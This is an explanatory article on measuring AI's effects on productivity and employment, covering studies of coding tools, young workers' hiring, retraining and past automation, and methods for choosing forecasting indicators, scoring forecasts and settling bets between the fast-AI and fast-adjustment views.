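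AI tools can greatly increase how much code developers write without increasing the release or use of software nearly as much. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) uses records of AI tool use and activity on GitHub, a site for sharing code, from more than 100,000 developers. It compares developers who adopted a tool with similar developers over time. Tools that complete a line of code raised the number of *commits*, or saved changes, by 40%. The cumulative gain was 140% with agents that work in a conversation and 180% with agents that work alone. But developers started only 50% more projects and released only 30% more software. In four app marketplaces, the number of new apps rose moderately, but total usage did not rise.

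Demirer and colleagues explain the loss by human bottlenecks: somebody still has to decide what to build, check the code and approve the release. They estimate an *elasticity of substitution* of 0.25 between AI and human effort, which means that more of one makes up poorly for a shortage of the other. If coding $C$ and the human work around it $H$ matter equally (an assumption made here for simplicity), output is

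$$Y = \left(0.5\,C^{-3} + 0.5\,H^{-3}\right)^{-1/3},$$

where the exponent −3 comes from (0.25 − 1)/0.25. Start with both at 1. If coding becomes 2.8 times as productive and nothing else changes, output rises by 24%, not far from the measured 30%. Infinitely fast coding would add only two more points. But if the firm also makes the human part 30% more productive, output rises by 59%.

The 24% and the 59% differ only in whether the firm has reorganised its human work, so this study comes close to measuring adaptation by firms. It suggests that software firms have adapted much more slowly than AI's capabilities have improved. The gap may be smaller than it looks, because an agent that saves its work more often makes more commits without writing more useful code. The gap could also close if firms find better ways to review code, which would take time, or if AI becomes good enough to review it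 for them, in which case better models would remove the bottleneck.

### The productivity J-curve

Firms pay to reorganise before they benefit from it, which can distort measured productivity. Suppose an insurer has 100 employees who handle 10,000 claims a month. It buys an AI system, and for two years ten employees stop handling claims to redesign forms, test the system and train colleagues. The other 90 handle 9,000 claims a month. Measured output per employee falls by 10%, because statisticians do not count the redesigned process as output. In the third year, all 100 employees return to claims and handle 12,000 a month. Measured productivity rises by a third from the previous year, although the insurer handles only 20% more claims than at the start.

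The dip and later rise form a J shape on a graph. Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson set out the argument in *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021). They estimated that US total factor productivity in 2017 would have been 15.9% higher than the official level if the statistics had counted investments of this kind that went with computers and software.

The J-curve makes productivity figures hard to use as evidence about AI. An insurer that wastes two years on a useless system shows the same dip as one that is about to handle 12,000 claims. Flat productivity is therefore consistent with either a coming boom or a disappointment. Telling them apart requires looking at how firms are reorganising, for instance at whether those that changed their processes early have begun to recover.

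Brynjolfsson, who has publicly bet on faster productivity growth, thinks it has begun. In February 2026 he argued in the *Financial Times* that US labour productivity (output per hour worked) had grown about 2.7% in 2025, nearly twice the average of the previous decade. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab, which he directs, quotes him as describing a move from an investment phase to a "harvest phase".

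There are good reasons to doubt that AI explains the rise. Productivity also grew by more than 2% in 2024, when people used generative AI in only about 4% of work hours. His estimate relied partly on a running forecast of 3.7% GDP growth for the last quarter of 2025, but the first official figure was 1.4%. Data centres also raise output per hour because they add capital.

The survey of work hours gives a rough upper limit on how much AI's time savings have added to productivity growth. Workers reported that AI saved them 1.6% of their hours in late 2024 and 2.2% in the second quarter of 2026. If they had turned all the saved time into extra output, this increase would have added about 0.4 percentage points a year to productivity growth. That is less than a third of the 1.3 points needed to raise growth from 1.4% to 2.7%. The estimate leaves out AI that runs without a worker and products that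 did not exist before, and workers may misjudge how much time they save. Still, the executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues expect AI to raise productivity at their own firms by just 1.4% over three years, or about half a point a year.

AI may well have contributed to growth in 2025, but one good year is not enough to tell how much. Several years of fast growth, led by the industries that use AI most, would be much harder to explain without AI.

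### Young workers in exposed jobs

Payroll records provide the best-known evidence that AI is already hurting some workers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses data from the payroll company ADP on 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month at a fixed set of firms. It sorts occupations into five groups by *exposure*, a rating of how far language models could help with or take over each occupation's tasks. Software developers and customer service agents are in the most exposed group, and home health aides are among the least exposed.

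"Canaries in the Coal Mine?" reported in August 2025 that employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI had fallen 13% relative to less exposed jobs, after controlling for changes that affected a whole firm. The August 2026 revision uses a simpler measure. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment in this age group fell about 11% in the two most exposed of five groups of jobs and rose about 10% in the other three. Dividing 0.89 by 1.10 gives 0.81, so employment in the exposed jobs is 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest. The same measure gave a gap of 15% a year earlier, so the gap has widened by four points. The 13% reported in 2025 can't be used for this comparison because it was measured differently.

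Experienced workers in the same occupations show no comparable gap. Firms are hiring fewer young people into exposed jobs, but young people already in those jobs are not losing them more often, since departures have fallen at least as much there as elsewhere. This matches the first stage of Amodei's prediction, in which managers stop opening new positions before they replace existing workers.

Even if AI caused all of the 21-percentage-point gap between −11% and +10%, the effect would be far too small to pull national employment below the thresholds that forecasters argue about. People aged 22 to 25 held 7.4% of the jobs in the ADP sample in November 2022, and 57% of those jobs were in the two most exposed groups, so the gap amounts to about 0.9% of all jobs in the sample.

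The same data contain some evidence of adaptation. The fall in exposed jobs reduced employment in the age group by about six percentage points, but growth in less exposed jobs offset about four of those, so the group's total employment fell by only 1.9%. Employment in every older group grew. Nobody knows how many graduates who would have become programmers became home health aides instead, or whether they are content with the change.

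Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe their results as early indicators rather than proof that AI is the cause. They tested rival explanations by comparing the most exposed fifth of occupations with the least exposed fifth while holding other occupational features constant.

| Held constant | Gap in employment growth, ages 22–25 |
|---|---|
| Nothing | −18 points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −18 points |
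| Remote work | −15 points |
| Share of college graduates | −9 points |
| All three | −8 points |

Holding education constant halves the gap, and with all three factors held constant it is no longer statistically significant. The pandemic may have left graduates less well prepared, or demand for them may have weakened for some reason other than AI. In either case, the −18 estimate overstates AI's effect. Alternatively, AI may be good at exactly what universities teach, in which case holding education constant removes part of AI's effect. Payroll data cannot distinguish between these explanations.

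The pandemic also makes the decline harder to interpret. Young people's employment in the most exposed jobs rose 13 points relative to the least exposed by mid-2020 and has since fallen by 30. The first 13 points of that fall reversed the earlier rise. The other 17 are hard to explain as a return to normal, because they took relative employment below its earlier level and the fall continued after interest rates had peaked.

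National surveys show a much smaller gap. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap was 13.2 points in the ADP sample but 2.2 points in the Census Bureau's American Community Survey, where the margin of error includes zero. Brynjolfsson and colleagues trace the discrepancy mainly to education, health care and public administration, and partly to new population weights in the national survey, in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), their summary of the revision. ADP's customers in the sample are larger than the average firm, and many are manufacturers. The 19% figure may therefore fit those firms much better than it fits the country as a whole.

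Two details favour AI as a cause. Employment has fallen mainly in occupations where people hand whole tasks to AI, and has held steady or grown where they mostly use it as an assistant. Excluding technology firms and computer occupations also changes the results little, so a slump in the technology industry cannot fully explain the falls.

By October 2026, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's monthly dashboard showed the decline deepening among the youngest workers and "muted evidence" of a similar pattern up to age 34. The pattern at older ages could mean that AI is starting to threaten more experienced staff. It could also mean that the workers first affected have grown older, because someone who wasn't hired at 24 in 2023 could be missing from the employed 27-year-olds in 2026.

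### Denmark and the mix of jobs

Bick and colleagues find that exposure explains only about half of the variation in AI adoption between workers. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, avoid inferring adoption from exposure by asking 25,000 Danish workers in 11 highly exposed occupations about chatbots directly. They linked the answers to government records of pay and hours through December 2024. They then compared how earnings and hours changed for adopters and non-adopters after ChatGPT appeared, and did the same for workplaces.

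They found no effect, and their estimates rule out changes of more than 2% in either direction. An earlier version, *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, reports the same result for early-career jobs and for people who use chatbots intensively. But employers did introduce new tasks, such as checking AI's output, and some adopters moved into better-paid occupations where chatbots are more useful, though too few to raise average earnings.

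This design isolates what happens to people and workplaces that adopt AI, which the payroll study cannot do, but the two studies could both be right. The Danish study compares adopters with others in the same labour market, so it would miss an effect that hit both equally. For example, it would find no difference if AI led all Danish marketing agencies to cut junior hiring by the same amount, including agencies that did not use AI but expected to or had lost customers. The Danish data also end in 2024, before agents could complete long tasks, and most of the growth in the American gap that is hardest to attribute to the pandemic or interest rates came later.

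Yale's Budget Lab takes a wider view. In *Evaluating the Impact of AI on the Labor Market* (2025), Martha Gimbel and colleagues tracked how fast the mix of occupations in the US was changing. Their index is the share of workers who would have to change occupation to restore the old mix:

$$D = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i \left| s_{i,t} - s_{i,0} \right|,$$

where $s_{i,t}$ is the share of workers in occupation $i$ at time $t$. If clerks shrink from 3% to 2% of workers and nurses grow from 2% to 3%, $D$ is one percentage point. After nearly three years of ChatGPT, the mix had changed only about one point more than in the same stretch of the early internet era, and much of the change had begun before ChatGPT.

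A low value of $D$ is good evidence against large disruption up to that date. It is weaker evidence about adaptation, because the occupational mix stays the same if few jobs are disappearing or if displaced clerks stay unemployed and still report their occupation as clerk. A high value might mean that AI had destroyed many jobs or that workers were moving quickly to better ones.

### After losing a job

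Since AI has displaced few people so far, the best evidence on how fast workers recover comes from other kinds of job loss. Every two years, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics surveys people who lost a job they had held for at least three years. About two thirds of those who lost such a job between 2021 and 2023 were working in January 2024. Unemployment was low at the time, and some of the remaining third had retired.

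Recovering from a layoff means regaining lost earnings as well as finding a job. In *Recessions and the Costs of Job Loss* (2011), Steven Davis and Till von Wachter followed American men after mass layoffs. Those laid off while national unemployment was below 6% lost the equivalent of 1.4 years of their former earnings over their careers, compared with 2.8 years' worth when unemployment was above 8%. So the speed at which workers adapt isn't fixed, and the more people AI displaces at once, the worse each of them is likely to do. In the formula for unemployment, a rise in job loss would itself reduce job finding.

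People often change occupation. Gueorgui Kambourov and Iourii Manovskii estimated that nearly a fifth of American men did so each year in the late 1990s, counting even moves between closely related occupations. Most such moves are small, such as from sales clerk to sales manager, and many are promotions, so they are a poor guide to how many accountants could become nurses. In Korinek and colleagues' data, only about one in ten managers and professionals who found work after unemployment left office work altogether.

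Could retraining raise that number? In *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?* (2018), Benjamin Hyman studied Trade Adjustment Assistance, a US programme for workers who lose their jobs because of imports. It pays for their retraining and supports their income in the meantime. Government investigators decide which groups of workers qualify, and some are more lenient than others. Hyman compared workers whose cases happened to go to lenient investigators with workers whose cases went to strict ones, which is close to a random experiment.

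Hyman found that workers in the programme gave up about $10,000 in earnings while they trained, but after ten years had earned about $50,000 more in total than similar workers outside it. About a third of the gain came from being more likely to have a job. The yearly advantage shrank and had disappeared by the tenth year. In an official evaluation published in 2012, however, the research firm Mathematica found that participants still earned less than similar unemployed workers four years after losing their jobs. Mathematica's comparison group may have differed from the participants in ways the evaluators could not see, so Hyman's result deserves more weight.

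For workers adapting to AI, the fact that the gains from retraining fade matters as much as the gains themselves. A machinist who trained as a bookkeeper in 2005 could use the new skill for years, but someone who retrains for an office job in 2027 may find that AI can do the work too. Few people can use the programme today, because Congress let it lapse for new applicants in 2022.

### Two earlier transitions

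Between 1920 and 1940, the telephone company AT&T replaced operators with mechanical switches in over half of the American network. Cities changed over at different times, which let James Feigenbaum and Daniel Gross compare them before and after in *Answering the Call of Automation* (2024). Although most operators' jobs disappeared, young women who came of age later were as likely to work as before, because offices and restaurants hired more of them. But women who had been operators were more likely, ten years later, to have left work or to be in a lower-paid occupation.

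Imports from China had a similar effect on American factory towns after 2000. David Autor, David Dorn, Gordon Hanson and colleagues followed workers and towns through 2019 in *Places versus People* (2025). After 2010 the affected areas gained back more jobs than they had lost, but the share of residents in work was still depressed in 2019. The recovery came mostly from people who had been too young to work when the imports arrived and took jobs in services such as health care and retail.

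In both cases the labour market adapted within one or two decades, largely because new workers went into other jobs, while many of those already in the trade never fully recovered. If the same pattern holds, an office worker who loses a career to AI in 2028 would still be affected in the late 2030s. But AT&T's switches took 20 years to reach half the network, which gave many operators time to leave on their own, whereas an AI model is available to every office with an internet connection on the day of its release.

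Newcomers usually adapt most easily because they have not yet spent years in one trade. With AI, however, the payroll data so far show experienced staff keeping their jobs and newcomers struggling to find them.

Some students already seem to be adjusting. Undergraduate enrolment in computer and information science at US universities fell by more than 12% in autumn 2026 and by 18% over two years, according to National Student Clearinghouse figures reported in *Student enrolment in US computer science programmes falls as AI takes jobs* (Business Standard, 2026). Total undergraduate enrolment rose slightly, so most of these students probably chose another subject. Graduate enrolment in the field fell by 27% over the two years, but graduate programmes rely heavily on foreign students, whose numbers depend on visa rules as well as on AI.

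We will not know for years whether this counts as good adaptation. Most students who avoided computer science in 2026 will graduate in 2030, when the job market may differ from the one that guided their choice. After the dot-com crash of 2000, students turned away from the subject for several years, and employers later complained of a shortage. Some students who now choose law or accounting may be moving to work that AI will do next.

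### Which measures move first

The measures in the table are roughly in the order in which a large shift to AI would affect them.

| Measure | When it moves | When data arrive |
|---|---|---|
| Work hours assisted by AI | As soon as workers use it | About a month after each quarter |
| New tasks and reorganisation | Months or years after adoption | Occasional surveys |
| Hiring of young workers | Usually before layoffs | Monthly |
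| University enrolment | A year or more after hiring weakens | Every autumn |
| Employment and unemployment rates | When many people lose work or cannot find it | Monthly |
| Measured productivity | After reorganisation starts to pay | Quarterly, with later revisions |
| Earnings of displaced workers | For a decade or more after job loss | Years later |

Hiring changes early because a firm can cancel a vacancy without dismissing anyone. But hiring also falls early in ordinary slowdowns, so weak hiring alone doesn't show that AI is the cause. Hours of AI use change even earlier, but they don't measure whether the user's job is at risk.

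Pay tends to respond late. In the ADP data, base salaries have hardly diverged between jobs that are more and less exposed to AI, even where employment of young workers has. Employers rarely cut the salaries of people they keep, and base salary excludes bonuses and shares, which could fall without showing up in the data. Employment rates can also respond late, because the people firms stop hiring are few at first and some of them find other work.

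The measures at the bottom of the table are the most informative about whether workers have adapted, but they arrive too late for a question that resolves in 2030. Hyman needed ten years of earnings data to see the benefit of retraining fade. A study of the same length that starts with people who lose their jobs to AI in 2027 could not finish before 2037.

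## Choosing indicators that separate the two predictions

An early indicator is worth following only if the two views assign different probabilities to its possible results. If everybody expects AI to score higher on exams next year, a higher score won't change anyone's forecast. The *likelihood ratio* is the probability of an observation if the fast-AI view is right, divided by its probability if the fast-adjustment view is right. An observation with a ratio of 1 doesn't favor either view.

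### How far an observation should move a forecast

Say that Chloe gives the fast-AI view an 80% chance of being right and Dan gives it 20%. By Bayes' rule, each should multiply their odds by the likelihood ratio:

$$\frac{P(F\mid E)}{P(A\mid E)} = \frac{P(F)}{P(A)} \times \frac{P(E\mid F)}{P(E\mid A)},$$

where $F$ is the fast-AI view, $A$ is the fast-adjustment view and $E$ is the observation. Chloe starts with odds of 4 to 1 and Dan with 1 to 4. A ratio of 1.5 takes Chloe to 6 to 1 and Dan to 1.5 to 4. A ratio of 10 takes them to 40 to 1 and 10 to 4.

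| | Chloe | Dan |
|---|---|---|
| Before the observation | 80% | 20% |
| After a likelihood ratio of 1.5 | 86% | 27% |
| After a likelihood ratio of 10 | 98% | 71% |

The stronger observation more than halves the gap between Dan and Chloe and leads Dan to side with her, while the weaker one leaves the gap about the same.

Weak observations can add up, but only if they are independent. Six independent observations, each with a ratio of 1.5, have a combined ratio of about 11. Suppose that hiring of young programmers falls, fewer students choose computer science, and more new graduates are out of work. If these were independent and each had a ratio of 1.5, Dan would move from 20% to 46%. If the hiring slump caused the other two, all three count as one piece of evidence, and Dan should move only to 27%.

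An indicator separates the two views less well if something other than AI could also produce it. Suppose a 5% fall in office employment by 2028 has a probability of 80% under the fast-AI view and 40% under the fast-adjustment view, because a recession could also cause it. The likelihood ratio is only 2. Now suppose the indicator also requires construction and factory employment to hold steady. The probability might then be 60% under the fast-AI view but 6% under the fast-adjustment view, because ordinary recessions hit builders and factory workers hard. The ratio rises to 10, although the outcome is less likely under both views.

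### The value of information

A high likelihood ratio isn't enough, because the event also has to have a fair chance of happening. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, a study for the Forecasting Research Institute, combine the two requirements in the *value of information*: how far learning the answer to one question is expected to move a forecast of another. They call the question that matters $U$ and the indicator question $c$:

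$$\mathrm{VOI} = P(c)\,K\big(P(U|c),P(U)\big) + P(\text{not } c)\,K\big(P(U|\text{not } c),P(U)\big)$$

$$K(q,p) = q\log\frac{q}{p} + (1-q)\log\frac{1-q}{1-p}$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence $K$ is zero if the new probability $q$ equals the old one $p$, and grows as they move apart. Dividing the result by the value of learning $U$ itself gives the share of the forecaster's uncertainty that the indicator is expected to remove.

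Here is what three invented indicators would be worth to Dan.

| Chance if fast-AI view is right | Chance if fast-adjustment view is right | Likelihood ratio of a yes | Dan after a yes | Dan after a no | Uncertainty removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 1.5 | 27% | 14% | 2.6% |
| 50% | 5% | 10 | 71% | 12% | 21% |
| 5% | 0.5% | 10 | 71% | 19% | 1.8% |

The indicator in the bottom row has the same likelihood ratio as the one above it, but it's less useful to Dan than the weak indicator at the top, because he sees only a 1.4% chance of a yes and a no would barely change his view. "Will a large bank replace all its staff with AI by 2028?" is probably this kind of question.

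McCaslin and colleagues also define the *value of discrimination*, which is how much two people should expect their disagreement to shrink when they learn the answer. By their formula, Chloe and Dan should expect the indicator in the middle row to shrink their disagreement by 19%, and the one in the top row by under 3%. The value can be negative if each person would take the same answer as support for their own side. Two people can check for this beforehand by each writing down how probable the observation is under both views.

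### The conditional-trees study

McCaslin and colleagues studied whether interviews with experts produce more informative questions than forecasting websites do. Their subject was human extinction caused by AI before 2100, not the economy.

1. They interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters for about an hour each, and asked for the probability of extinction.
2. Each interviewee thought of events that might happen by an early date, usually 2030, and would raise that probability a lot. The events had to be at least 10% likely. The interviewee picked the best one and gave a new probability of extinction assuming that it happened.
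3. They did the same for later dates, such as 2050 and 2070. The result was a *conditional tree*, a chain of events in which each changes the probability of what follows.
4. Staff turned the events into 75 questions with resolution criteria.
5. Eight superforecasters spent about a minute on each question, then about 20 minutes on each of a much smaller selection. They estimated how likely the event was and how likely extinction would be if it happened.
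6. They also rated ten popular AI questions from the websites Metaculus and Manifold.

The interview questions that resolve by 2030 were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones. If there were no real difference, chance would produce a difference this large about one time in forty. Those that resolve in 2050–70 were eleven times as informative, but that difference was not statistically significant. Popular questions about AI-made films and about language models playing chess scored almost zero. One of the better questions was whether revenue from deep learning, the technique behind current AI, would double every two years until 2030. It removed 1.7% of the superforecasters' uncertainty.

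The ninefold advantage is fragile because much of it comes from one superforecaster's answer. The top-rated question for 2030 asked whether AI systems would keep large numbers of people from voting, travelling or using their money. This superforecaster gave that a 0.5% chance, but would have raised the probability of extinction a hundredfold if it happened. Without that answer, the question's average score falls from 3.6% to about 0.5%, and the overall advantage falls from ninefold to roughly sixfold. The comparison was also somewhat uneven, because most of the interview questions reached the final round through good ratings in an earlier one, while the researchers chose the others for their popularity.

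The questions themselves do not apply to a dispute about jobs, but some of the lessons do. Interviewees tended to propose dramatic, unlikely events, which are worth little for the same reason as Dan's third indicator. The experts and superforecasters also valued different questions. The experts ranked whether machines would match human intelligence by 2040 third of 13, while the superforecasters ranked it twelfth. In a comment on its summary, the Forecasting Research Institute warns against reading much into any one of the experts' figures, since only four to six experts rated each question. Still, it would be unwise to let one side of the economic dispute choose the indicators alone.

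Molly (2025), in *Conditional Forecasting as Model Parameterization*, suggests that two people who disagree should make forecasts on each other's trees. They might then discover that one of them had never considered something the other finds decisive. Language models may also make the questions easier to write. At a small tournament in 2023, participants rated questions from a specially trained version of GPT-3.5 as more informative, on average, than those other participants had written.

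### What both sides already expect

In July 2025, Thomas Larsen of *AI 2027*, Sayash Kapoor and others spent two days at a workshop at CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, looking for strongly held disagreements about the next few years, but found none. That November, Larsen, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland published a joint statement with Kapoor and Narayanan, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. Much of it concerns *strong AGI*, meaning AI that can do virtually everything the best humans can, including learning and adapting to new situations, but faster and more cheaply.

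| Expectation | Who holds it | Can it separate the views? | Evidence by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI may beat experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028 | Both | No | Largely happening |
| AI may still fail at simple errands, such as booking a flight, at the end of 2029 | Both | Only if AI becomes reliable early | One test, with two errors |
| Until strong AGI, people whose tasks AI takes over can probably switch to others, and firms adopt AI gradually | Both | Not between these authors | Mostly holding, except perhaps for young workers |
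| In early 2029, people still do most jobs and AI can't independently discover new science | Both | Only if it fails | Jobs as expected, science in doubt |
| AI will matter at least as much as the internet | Both | No | Too early |
| Strong AGI will more likely than not arrive within a decade | *AI 2027* authors | Yes | Not settled |
| Progress will speed up dramatically when AI fully automates AI research | *AI 2027* authors | Yes | Not settled |
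| People will still outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least 50 years | Narayanan and Kapoor | Yes, but very late | Not settled |

ARC-AGI-3 was named as a test that AI might master by 2027 or 2028, and GPT-6 Astra has already nearly mastered it. This shouldn't change either side's view much, because they disagree about what such scores mean for real work. Narayanan and Kapoor think an AI could solve every problem in a programming benchmark and still be unable to replace a programmer. *AI 2027* accepts that there is a gap between benchmark scores and real work but treats it as smaller.

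Early success on simple errands would support the prediction of fast AI progress, but continued failure would surprise neither side. The *AI 2027* team thinks these failures could plausibly end within five years and probably will within ten, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect them to last much longer. In *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities*, Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues report that an AI agent built an iPhone app and published it in Apple's App Store with only two errors, one of which a person had to fix. That is impressive for a long and untidy job, but a single app cannot show how often an agent would fail, and both sides expect AI to do well on average long before it is reliable.

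The expectation about jobs matters most for the economic dispute. Even *AI 2027* says that, before strong AGI, displaced people will probably be able to move to other tasks. Steady employment in 2027 or 2028 would therefore not be evidence against its forecast, although it would count against Amodei's warning about unemployment. So anyone using an indicator to settle the dispute has to know which version of the fast-AI view it is meant to test.

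The expectation about science looks the least likely to hold, especially in mathematics, where AI now scores close to the maximum on very advanced problems. But the authors did not define "independently", and they could disagree about whether an AI works independently when it finds a proof for a problem that a person chose.

People who agree that something will probably not happen can still give it very different probabilities. All five authors doubted that strong AGI would arrive before 2029, but Kokotajlo, Larsen and Lifland, who wrote *AI 2027*, agreed "only barely". Their median dates were by then 2030, 2033 and 2035 respectively, a few years later than when they published the scenario. Suppose one side gives strong AGI before 2029 a 35% chance and the other gives it 2%. If it arrives by then, the likelihood ratio is 17.5 in favour of fast AI. If it doesn't, the ratio is about 1.5 in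 favour of fast adjustment, which would hardly change anyone's mind.

### Is AI speeding up AI research?

The authors disagree most about what happens when AI automates AI research, and progress there could show up years before a change in employment. The obvious indicator is the share of research work that AI does, but it separates the views poorly. CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, a 2026 report on the workshop, describes four ways that automation could go:

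- In an *explosion*, AI takes over more and more of the work, and research becomes ten, a hundred and then a thousand times as productive.
- In a *fizzle*, AI also takes over more and more of the work, but each advance contributes too little to the next, and progress levels off.
- Under *Amdahl's law*, AI speeds up some tasks, such as coding, while the tasks it cannot do limit the overall pace.
- In an *expanding pie*, people keep finding new kinds of research work that AI cannot yet do.

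In all four cases, AI does a growing share of today's research tasks at first. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) add in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* that companies may need more automation just to keep progress at its present pace. A better indicator than this share is how much AI improves each year for a given amount of computing power. If AI's share of the work doubles and the yearly improvement stays the same, that favours a bottleneck.

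AI companies hold much of the evidence. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* proposes 14 metrics they could track, including how researchers spend their time and how research budgets divide between capital and labour. None of these metrics is reliable alone. For example, a company might spend more on capital because AI has replaced researchers, or because computer chips have become more expensive.

Even a clear speed-up would not show whether skill at AI research carries over to insurance or nursing. CSET reports that the workshop participants also disagreed about this.

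### Adoption and employment figures

Sarma and colleagues think the speed of adoption is especially hard to settle with early data. The quick uptake of chatbots suggests barriers are low, but the lack of large economic effects could reflect either slow integration or the J-curve.

Indicators of AI adoption are more useful when they record why firms hold back. *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?*, which derives its indicators from a slow and a fast scenario, treats regulation and entrenched interests as weak evidence about AI itself. A hospital that is waiting for a licence may already have an excellent AI system. If it is waiting because the system cannot cope with its records, the delay is evidence of slow AI progress as well as slow adoption. Staff gain time to adapt in either case, but the wait for a licence could end sooner because a licence can arrive suddenly.

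Employment figures for 2030 may be ambiguous too. Labour force participation among people aged 16 and over was 62.6% in 2025. Economists in Karger and colleagues' survey expected it to be between 54.7% (10th percentile) and 62.3% (90th percentile) in 2030 if AI progress is rapid, according to InvestmentNews' *Economists expect AI to lift growth, but not transform it*. A rate of 62% would therefore be compatible with rapid AI progress, but ageing alone could also produce it, while a rate of 55% would be much harder to explain without AI.

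### Eight indicators

The table includes both early and late indicators because the earliest tend to have the most rival explanations. Neither side has published forecasts for most of them, so the entries follow from each side's arguments. The fast-AI column uses a schedule closer to Amodei's than to that of *AI 2027*, which predicts little job loss before strong AGI. The table lists the patient and excited camps of the fast-adjustment view separately where they disagree. The rows on job finding, pay and unemployment are the most useful for testing the excited camp's predictions.

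| Indicator | Fast-AI view expects | Fast-adjustment view expects | When the answer arrives | What else could cause it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI meets an employer's full standard on the employer's own office work | On most tasks by 2028 | Patient: on a minority. Excited: possibly on most | Within months of each new model | Easy tasks, or organisers who drop tasks once AI masters them |
| Yearly AI improvement for a given amount of computing power | Speeds up several times over as AI takes over research | Stays near its past pace, even if AI does more of the work | 2027–28, if companies publish data | Bigger research teams, or one lucky discovery |
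| Routine cases that firms let AI finish without a worker | Most cases in several office industries by 2028 | Patient: few outside software and customer service. Excited: many | Occasional surveys | Executives who overstate their use of AI |
| Experienced staff in exposed jobs, compared with other jobs | Numbers fall by 2028 as hiring freezes turn into layoffs | Patient: little change. Excited: a fall, offset by growth elsewhere | Monthly | Offshoring, interest rates, early retirement |
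| Job finding among laid-off office workers | Slows as layoffs rise | Holds up, with more people moving into other kinds of work | After a year or so, because monthly samples are small | A recession |
| Office workers' pay, compared with other workers' | Falls clearly behind by 2030 | Roughly keeps pace | Quarterly, but pay reacts late | More graduates, or a shortage of manual workers |
| Unemployment among office workers, compared with everyone else | Becomes the higher of the two by 2030 | Stays the lower of the two | Monthly | A financial crisis, or government job cuts |
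| US employment rate at ages 25–54 in 2030 | Below 78% | Near 80% | March 2031 | A recession, or more parents staying at home |

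## Scoring rules and bets

Indicators like these can settle an argument only if both sides state probabilities beforehand and somebody grades them afterwards. The most common grade is the *Brier score*, the squared distance between the forecast and the outcome:

$$B = (p - o)^2$$

Here $p$ is the stated probability, and $o$ is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A perfect forecast scores 0, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. (Some organisers add the squared errors for "yes" and "no" together, which doubles every figure.)

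Suppose Emma gives a 70% chance that the US employment rate at ages 25–54 will average below 78% in 2030, and Felix gives 20%.

| | Emma (70%) | Felix (20%) |
|---|---|---|
| The rate averages below 78% | 0.09 | 0.64 |
| It averages 78% or more | 0.49 | 0.04 |

The Brier score is a *proper scoring rule*, which means that forecasters expect their best score when they state what they believe. If Emma believes the chance is $q$ and states $p$, her expected score is

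$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = q(1-q) + (p-q)^2.$$

She can't change the first term, and the second is zero only if she states her true belief. If she believes 70%, she expects a score of 0.21 for saying 70% and 0.30 for saying 100%. If the organisers graded her on the plain distance between forecast and outcome instead of its square, she would expect 0.42 for saying 70% and 0.30 for saying 100%, so she would do better by exaggerating. Offering a prize only for first place also tempts people to exaggerate, because bold forecasts are more likely to finish first.

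A single question can't show who is the better forecaster. Even if 70% is exactly right, there is a 30% chance that the employment rate stays above 78% and Felix gets the better score. Over ten unrelated questions of the same kind, he would get the better total score only about 5% of the time. But questions about unemployment, office pay and graduate hiring in 2030 are related. If all ten depend on how quickly firms replace office staff, they will all resolve the same way, and Felix's chance of winning by luck will again be 30%. Questions about elections or exchange rates would avoid this problem, but skill at those may not carry over to questions about AI.

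Scores can be compared only between people who answered the same questions, because anyone can get a good score, close to zero, by picking easy ones. The forecasting site GJ Open ranks people only against others forecasting on the same set of questions, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)*.

### Finding odds that both accept

Emma and Felix could also bet by trading a contract that pays $100 if the employment rate averages below 78%. The contract is worth $70 to Emma and $20 to Felix, so both expect to gain if she buys it from him at any price in between. At $45, she risks $45 to win $55, and each expects to gain $25.

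If one person stakes $a$ that an event will happen and another stakes $b$ that it won't, the bet breaks even at a probability of $a/(a+b)$. Both should accept if this lies between their probabilities for the event. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) records that in August 2026 the philosopher William MacAskill and two others staked $60,000 that US output per person would grow by at least 15% in a single year by the end of 2033. The economist Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho staked $240,000 against it. The break-even probability is 60/300, or 20%.

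A bet therefore reveals less about someone's beliefs than a scored forecast. If both bettors care only about money, the bet implies that MacAskill puts the chance above 20% and Moll puts it below, but MacAskill's estimate could be 25% or 90%. Marginal Revolution's *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) calls the disagreement genuine and sides with Moll.

Long Bets, a public register of wagers, requires both sides to stake the same amount, at least $200, and gives the winnings to charity, according to *Long Bets as Charitable Giving Opportunity*. At even odds, two people who put the chance of an event at 40% and 5% would both want the "no" side. To bet against each other, they have to change the event until one of them thinks it more likely than not, usually by lowering the threshold.

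### The Brynjolfsson–Gordon wager

The best-known bet on AI and the economy is on Long Bets. Brynjolfsson bet economist Robert Gordon of Northwestern University that US private nonfarm business labour productivity growth would average over 1.8% a year from the first quarter of 2020 to the last quarter of 2029. The loser gives $400 to charity, though Brynjolfsson calls the wager "more of a reputational bet" in Marketplace's *Economists are betting on an AI productivity boom* (2025).

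Brynjolfsson argued that AI affects almost every industry and speeds up discovery. He expected the dip in his J-curve to be shorter than the roughly 30 years electricity took to raise productivity, because AI needs no special hardware or skills. In his own research, customer service agents became up to 34% more productive with a language model.

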